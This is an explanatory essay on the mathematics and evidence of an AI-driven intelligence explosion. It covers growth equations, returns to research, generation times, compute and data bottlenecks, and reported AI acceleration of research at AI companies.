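Once AI does most of AI R&D, each improvement in AI also changes how soon the next one arrives. Progress could then slow down, stay steady or run away, depending on how strong this effect is. Researchers usually describe the effect with a short equation, and much of the disagreement over intelligence explosions is about the size of one number in it.

### The growth equation

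Let A be an AI system's ability or, because ability is so hard to measure, its efficiency. The equation is

rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how much faster A improves when A is already high. If A doubles, its rate of change rises 1.4-fold when p is 0.5, 2-fold when p is 1, and 2.8-fold when p is 1.5.

The table compares three systems that start at 1. In each, k is 0.693 a year, so A doubles every year when p is 1.

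| Years | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8 | no value |

When p is below 1, A grows forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A grows toward infinity as a particular date approaches. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date, which is a mathematical singularity.

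The date is not hard to work out. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed, which is kA^p. If p is above 1, these times shrink so quickly that they have a finite total even when A goes all the way from its starting level, A₀, to infinity. The total is

time to the asymptote = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

With p = 1.5, A₀ = 1 and k = 0.693, this is 1 / (0.693 × 0.5), or about 2.9 years. The first doubling takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before.

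The percentage growth rate in this example is proportional to the square root of A, so it is ten times its starting value when A reaches 100, after about 2.6 years. A then goes from 100 to infinity in the remaining three and a half months.

With p equal to 2, the equation roughly describes past human population growth. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. Such growth produces the kind of curve that von Foerster fitted in 1960.

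### Where the exponent comes from

The equation doesn't explain why p should have one value rather than another. For that, most recent work borrows a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the rate of change of technology depends on the amount of research labor, L, and on the technology that already exists:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 52%. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

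If the number of researchers never changes, p is 1 − β, which is below 1. Progress then slows down, so even exponential growth requires more and more researchers.

AI can remove this limit by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A is their efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labor is therefore compute multiplied by efficiency, or C × A, and substituting this for L gives

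rate of change of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C^λ is constant, so p = 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues describe such exponents as the sum of two feedback loops. One comes from the difficulty of finding new ideas and contributes 1 − β. The other comes from the research that better AI can do and contributes λ in this case.

The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Because β is positive, this is the same as λ/β being greater than 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, so progress speeds up. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, so progress slows down.

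In *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, once both are growing at constant rates. If r is 1.5, research effort that grows by 10% a year makes efficiency grow by about 15% a year. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the work of human scientists, before AI has automated anything.

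Notation differs between papers, and Ord writes r for the exponent that this section calls p. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, his r would be 1.2, while Erdil and colleagues would report 1.5. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1, so a reader who confuses them will still judge correctly whether progress speeds up, but will misjudge how fast.

### A toy model of returns to research

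Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show what r means. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which take two researchers three months. The third needs 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

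Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series of doublings takes 2 / (1 − 0.75), or eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. If each doubling needs three times as many, r is about 0.63, and if it needs 1.5 times as many, r is about 1.7.

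Progress with r below 1 can still be very fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but efficiency has still increased about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### What the simple model leaves out

Because A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, but not necessarily in its intelligence. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

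The model also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this oddly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. An r of 3 for efficiency therefore could not make up for an r of 0.8 for capability.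 This model seems more realistic than the simple one, and an explosion is harder to achieve under it.

Other feedback loops left out so far make a singularity easier to reach. Better AI can help design chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of feedback. In its simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of other research produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

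The value of p can also change. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress may accelerate at one level of A but stop accelerating at a higher one, for example because some input runs short.

### Why improvement in steps changes the result

Equations of this kind treat progress as continuous, so an improvement starts speeding up research the moment someone discovers it. In reality, a better training method speeds up research only after a developer has used it to train a model and put that model to work. The time this cycle takes is called the generation time. In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that accounting for it changes the mathematics a great deal.

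Suppose p is 2, k is 1 a year and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the AI instead improves only once a year, by the square of its current level, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every step.

A stronger feedback effect wouldn't change this. If every step takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many steps fit into a finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by a finite date.

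Generation times can also shrink, and Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions under which this produces a mathematical singularity. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth trip round the loop and ΔAₙ the amount that trip adds to A. Then

A has a mathematical singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

where Σ means the sum over all the trips. In words, generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those trips must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts, and the second the boundlessness condition.

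The Zeno condition requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the times still shrink toward zero, but the total grows without limit. The first million generations take a little over 14 years.

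A singularity depends mainly on how quickly each generation produces the next, and much less on how much each one improves. Adding the same small gain every time is enough, and the gains can even shrink, provided that they don't shrink too quickly. But even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that fall too slowly.

When progress comes in steps of fixed length, growth normally has no asymptote even if it is faster than exponential. It is faster than exponential whenever doubling A eventually more than doubles the gain from each step. Such growth is impossible in the continuous equation with a fixed p, because any p above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. More general continuous equations allow it only in a narrow range, for example when the rate of change is proportional to A × log A, a form that Kurzweil preferred because it avoids infinity.

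Doubling time differs from generation time because it also depends on how much each generation adds. In the example with yearly steps, A increases about 1,800-fold in the fifth year. That is nearly eleven doublings, or about one every five weeks, although the generation time is still a year. Doubling times can fall toward zero without a singularity if they fall only because the gains are getting larger.

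### How short a generation could become

Forethought thinks the time needed to train each new generation of AI could keep falling. If researchers made training 30 times more efficient, they could make the next run three times shorter and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. If such gains continued, the length of training runs could approach zero. Forethought concludes that the need to train new models would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

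Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but there is probably a limit to how much a better scaffold can improve results while the model stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to have an effect, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

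Ord has the better argument about whether there could be a literal singularity. Halving a two-month training run ten times would shorten it to less than an hour and a half, but this would require using a thousandfold gain in efficiency entirely for speed, and a singularity would require the halving to go on forever. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense requires much less, since years of advances could fit into months even if every generation still took a week. Forethought could therefore be right that training time would not prevent an explosion.

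### Solomonoff's example

In the simplest version of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the work of making them faster. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the AI then works twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

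Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

| Doubling | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a three-month minimum | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Month 24 | Month 24 | 2 times |
| 2nd | Month 36 | Month 36 | 4 times |
| 3rd | Month 42 | Month 42 | 8 times |
| 4th | Month 45 | Month 45 | 16 times |
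| 5th | Month 46.5 | Month 48 | 32 times |
| 6th | Month 47.3 | Month 51 | 64 times |
| 8th | Month 47.8 | Month 57 | 256 times |

The two histories are identical for 45 months. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially instead of reaching a singularity, with four doublings, or 16-fold growth, each year. At the end of the fourth year, its computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. A year later they are 512 times as fast.

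This series is Ord's simplification. In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the cost of computing halves every four years and the yearly budget for AI researchers is fixed. Solomonoff starts from the point at which AI could match the whole community of computer scientists for $100 million. If $10 million is spent each year from then on, the model reaches infinity after about 11 years. Cutting the budget to a tenth delays this by only about ten years, because falling costs soon matter more than the budget.

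Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected growth of at least 100-fold over those 11 years. To illustrate the effect of a scientific community 100 times as large, he imagined relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

### The phases of an explosion

The example with a three-month minimum resembles the course that Ord finds plausible for a real intelligence explosion. He assumes that each trip round the loop multiplies A by about the same factor, and he divides the process into four phases:

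| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Generation times reach their minimum | Exponential again, but much steeper |
| 3 | A approaches a ceiling | Slows down and levels off |

In Solomonoff's example, phase 1 lasts three and a half years and phase 2 begins with the fourth doubling. If each generation added a fixed amount to A instead of multiplying it, A would grow linearly in phase 2. The phases might also overlap or be missing, because A could reach a ceiling before generation times reached their minimum.

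Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion could stop before producing a perfect reasoner, the endpoint people often assume. The AI that starts the process might have flaws that keep it from getting far. Training data might lack information that nobody has written down. Even the best possible neural network might be much worse than some other kind of algorithm, and the best silicon chip might be much worse than what physics allows. Energy is another limit, since the Sun is the only star within easy reach.

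Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not reliably predict chaotic systems such as the weather far in advance.

How high the lowest ceiling is matters more than whether one exists. Forethought sees no reason to expect it just above human level, and notes that the first AI able to automate AI R&D will probably use vastly more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that AI learning could become much more efficient. It is weaker evidence about how much more capable an AI could become because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a ceiling on ability could stop capabilities from accelerating even while efficiency continued to accelerate.

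### What growth rates can and cannot reveal

No serious author treats the infinity as a prediction, but the equation can still be useful because it may fit well over a wide range of A before it fails. In the example with p at 1.5, A reaches 10,000 only about 11 days before the asymptote. If the equation held until then and failed immediately afterward, A would not become infinite on the predicted date, but that date would still be a very good estimate of when A reached 10,000.

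It is much harder to tell from the early part of a curve whether it is heading for a singularity. Suppose A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. Fitting the equation with a fixed p to these figures would suggest an asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and would remain finite in every later month, even though its growth kept accelerating.

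A measured p above 1 is some evidence of a coming singularity, but not proof, because a singularity depends on what happens at every future level of A, and the effect measured now could weaken or strengthen later. Measurements are also noisy, and when p is close to 1, a small error could make a slowdown look like a runaway, or the reverse.

Taking the logarithm of A, as the Elo scale does with chess strength, turns exponential growth into a straight line and can turn some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth. It cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite. But some measures of narrow ability can become infinite while others stay finite.

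Ord therefore recommends tracking generation times as well as capabilities, and suggests that governments could require the leading developers to report how long their main training runs and reinforcement learning take. If capabilities were growing faster and faster while training runs still took three months, the acceleration would have to come from larger gains per generation, and outsiders would have about three months to react between generations. If the runs were shrinking from months to weeks to days, outsiders would have less and less time to react.

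## What could hold the feedback loop back

In the simple growth equation, fully automated AI research speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The equation assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that nothing else it needs runs short. Chan and colleagues think AI-driven growth in research could overcome the likely obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and there is hardly any evidence on some obstacles.

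### Diminishing returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

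The data behind these estimates are weak, and the ranges of uncertainty include values below 1. The number of papers about language models is a poor measure of the research effort behind them, because the models also use designs inspired by computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress.

They also estimated research effort from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. The company's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as they estimate, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96. This measure ignores academic research, which OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

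Jones designed his model for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion might multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold in a few years. The model has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. The estimates make an r above 1 plausible, but they can't establish that r would stay above 1 under such different conditions.

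### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

A million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips for their experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the other. This table shows total research effort when the number of researchers grows but the chips do not, giving both inputs equal weight:

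| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort. An explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

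They estimated σ from the staffing, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the companies' response should show how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much research compute per employee. Compute and researchers would be good substitutes, and an explosion would be possible.

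Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because models have grown so quickly. If the price of computing halves while frontier models come to need eight times as much of it, an experiment near the frontier costs four times as much as before. In the data, wages became a smaller share of research spending, and compute a larger one. Measured in raw compute, the price was falling, and a growing share is what we would expect if compute can replace other things. But the price was rising when measured in frontier experiments, and companies would then spend a growing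 share if they could not manage without them.

Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the analysis should not have changed the answer. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Both also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. One check that priced compute differently lowered the raw-compute estimate of σ to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, although it moves σ from above 1 to below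 it.

Even the intermediate case, σ = 1, would undermine the optimistic estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, r falls to a third of its value, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

Better small experiments might solve the problem. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. One such improvement would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests might. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small experiments already works.

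Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They add that this pattern may partly reflect what companies were looking for, since companies that expected to have far more chips every year had little reason to search for methods that make the most of a fixed number. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might find different improvements.

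A compute bottleneck could also arrive late. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if experiments and insight are complements, acceleration could last only until compute ran short. The amount of progress before then would depend on how strongly the two complement each other, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of that.

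### Data and checkable answers

Training also needs data. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding, largely because they avoid this problem. Every attempt that a computer checks provides new training data. In biology, testing one idea can require a laboratory experiment, and the result may still be ambiguous.

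Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI research is more like mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes his argument that both fields reward great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring areas, and that both let AI practice on problems with checkable answers. Some AI research is easy to check in this way. A computer can time a faster version of a program in seconds, but a new network design may need a large and expensive training run before anyone can tell whether it is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel himself says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

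Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and an earlier study suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models make better use of the data they have. If most of the progress came from better data, some of the gains will be hard to repeat, because removing bad text from a training set helps only once. Companies can more easily make new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them.

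### Tasks and training runs that take time

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding, running analyses and writing up, and ten on deciding what to try and making sense of surprising results. If AI makes the 90 days of work instant but cannot help with the rest, the project still takes ten days, and further improvements in coding cannot shorten it. This tenfold speedup is the limit in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

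If AI did the 90 days of work only ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, more than five times faster than before. Making that work instant would not quite double the speed again. To finish in five days, AI would have to do half of the judgment as well.

How long this brake lasts depends on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli models this as the percentage by which the share falls when AI technology improves by 1%. If that figure is 0.5%, the technology has to improve fourfold to cut the share from 10% to 5%. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

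Training runs also limit the loop's speed, because even a perfect researcher has to wait for them. If a company needs nine months to produce a new model and the training run takes three of them, making everything else instant would make the cycle only three times faster. Companies can partly avoid this wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could help, so it is unclear how short Ord's generation times could become.

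### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question of whether AI progress can speed itself up to three numbers that researchers could measure. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing increases when another increases by 1%. Progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates when

returns to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

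Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even if the company developing the AI never adds another chip or employee. The factors in the feedback loop multiply one another, so a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop. For example, a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce how much a more capable AI adds to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research effort at 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the ECI, the capability index they use. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which would then triple efficiency again. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about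 15% more productive.

The estimated gain so far is smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would give the loop a little under 60% of the strength it needs.

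Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures only the productivity of people, and research depends on compute too. If labor accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, making labor four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per ECI point, which would leave the loop with less than a fifth of the required strength.

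Company spending on AI researchers gives another way to estimate the same number. Fairly old data suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of an AI. How much that point adds to research depends on AI's share of the R&D budget. Even at 35%, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all R&D spending for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the real share but think it is probably still low.

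The loop is probably getting stronger, since the same gain in capability helps research more once AI can do useful research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI has become much more useful there, but it also means that research inputs have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower the estimated returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

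A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. In one model, if these inputs grow steadily, a loop at 56% of the threshold strength makes efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop.

### Acceleration only at checkable tasks

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. AI might become superhuman at optimizing training code and accelerate gains in algorithmic efficiency, while its ability to run a hospital improved slowly for lack of data. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in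 messier fields.

Progress within AI research could be uneven too. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stop until somebody improved the other. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

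A narrow acceleration could still spread to other fields. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help it in fields where data are scarce. Without such a discovery, algorithmic efficiency could rise very quickly and still not produce ASI, which has to be capable across many fields.

### Naam's skeptical case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to a runaway. Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. His estimate is much more pessimistic than their rough calculation, but counting labor as only a third of research effort, as above, is enough to produce a gap of about fivefold.

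Smith, who published the essay on his economics blog, summarizes the rest of Naam's case. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process. Each improvement in AI also speeds up research less than the last, so further acceleration would take exponentially more money and compute. Naam thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he also questions whether large numbers of agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable.

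The argument about resources is strong. Efficiency has tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so the record doesn't show what would happen if effort stopped growing. Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration has held up less well. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated, although each unit of progress also costs more. METR's November report on Anthropic attributes most of a recent speed-up there to AI.

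Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His figure also describes the current loop, and the fivefold gap would narrow if AI took over the judgment that people still supply.

### More chips and more money

All these estimates hold the supply of chips fixed, but revenue from better AI can also pay for more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job. It might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips. AI workers could help speed up production, and the new chips would run more AI workers.

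This would directly relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory of connected loops by adding the loops' strengths. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops need to add only 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. In one economic loop, a more capable AI earns money, the money buys compute for training, and the compute makes the next AI more capable, even without better algorithms.

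A version of this is already happening inside AI companies. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still provide most of the money they spend. There is much less evidence of it in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

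The economic loops could slow down if economic growth is too weak to pay for ever larger investments in AI. Local opposition could also slow them. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

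## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can mean only that AI helps researchers with their work. It can also mean that AI helps so much that a company's models improve twice as fast as before, or that it has set off an acceleration that would continue even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

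There is strong evidence that AI helps with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nobody has shown that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

### What AI companies report about their own work

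In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the new code, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months before. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains AI. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the program's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

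Anthropic published these figures days after filing to sell shares to the public, and no outsider has audited them. They are also mostly about coding, so they don't show how much research Claude can complete on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers more of the research process. Until June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

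The same post also reports that the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, which range from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. The agents were doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their work.

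*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures that OpenAI released in November. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Reliability is a bigger problem than these averages suggest. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' internal data implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. A researcher who delegates longer tasks has to spend time checking the results.

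Google lists its own thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold increase in code as almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out the real gain. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking and planning, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest model,

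researcher speedup = (increase in code)^(original share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer hardly changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here expresses how well extra code can replace other work:

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

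If extra code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers spend the time they save on thinking, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If extra code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the increase.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range, and assuming AI helps less with the most important code, reduces the estimated speedup to about two times. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers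 about 2.5 times as productive.

Research also depends on compute, so overall progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa cites an estimate that a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes research overall about 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling the speed of research requires a 3.5-fold gain.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then and their users have had more practice, but people may still misjudge the effect. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) typically reported that AI let them work three times as fast but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

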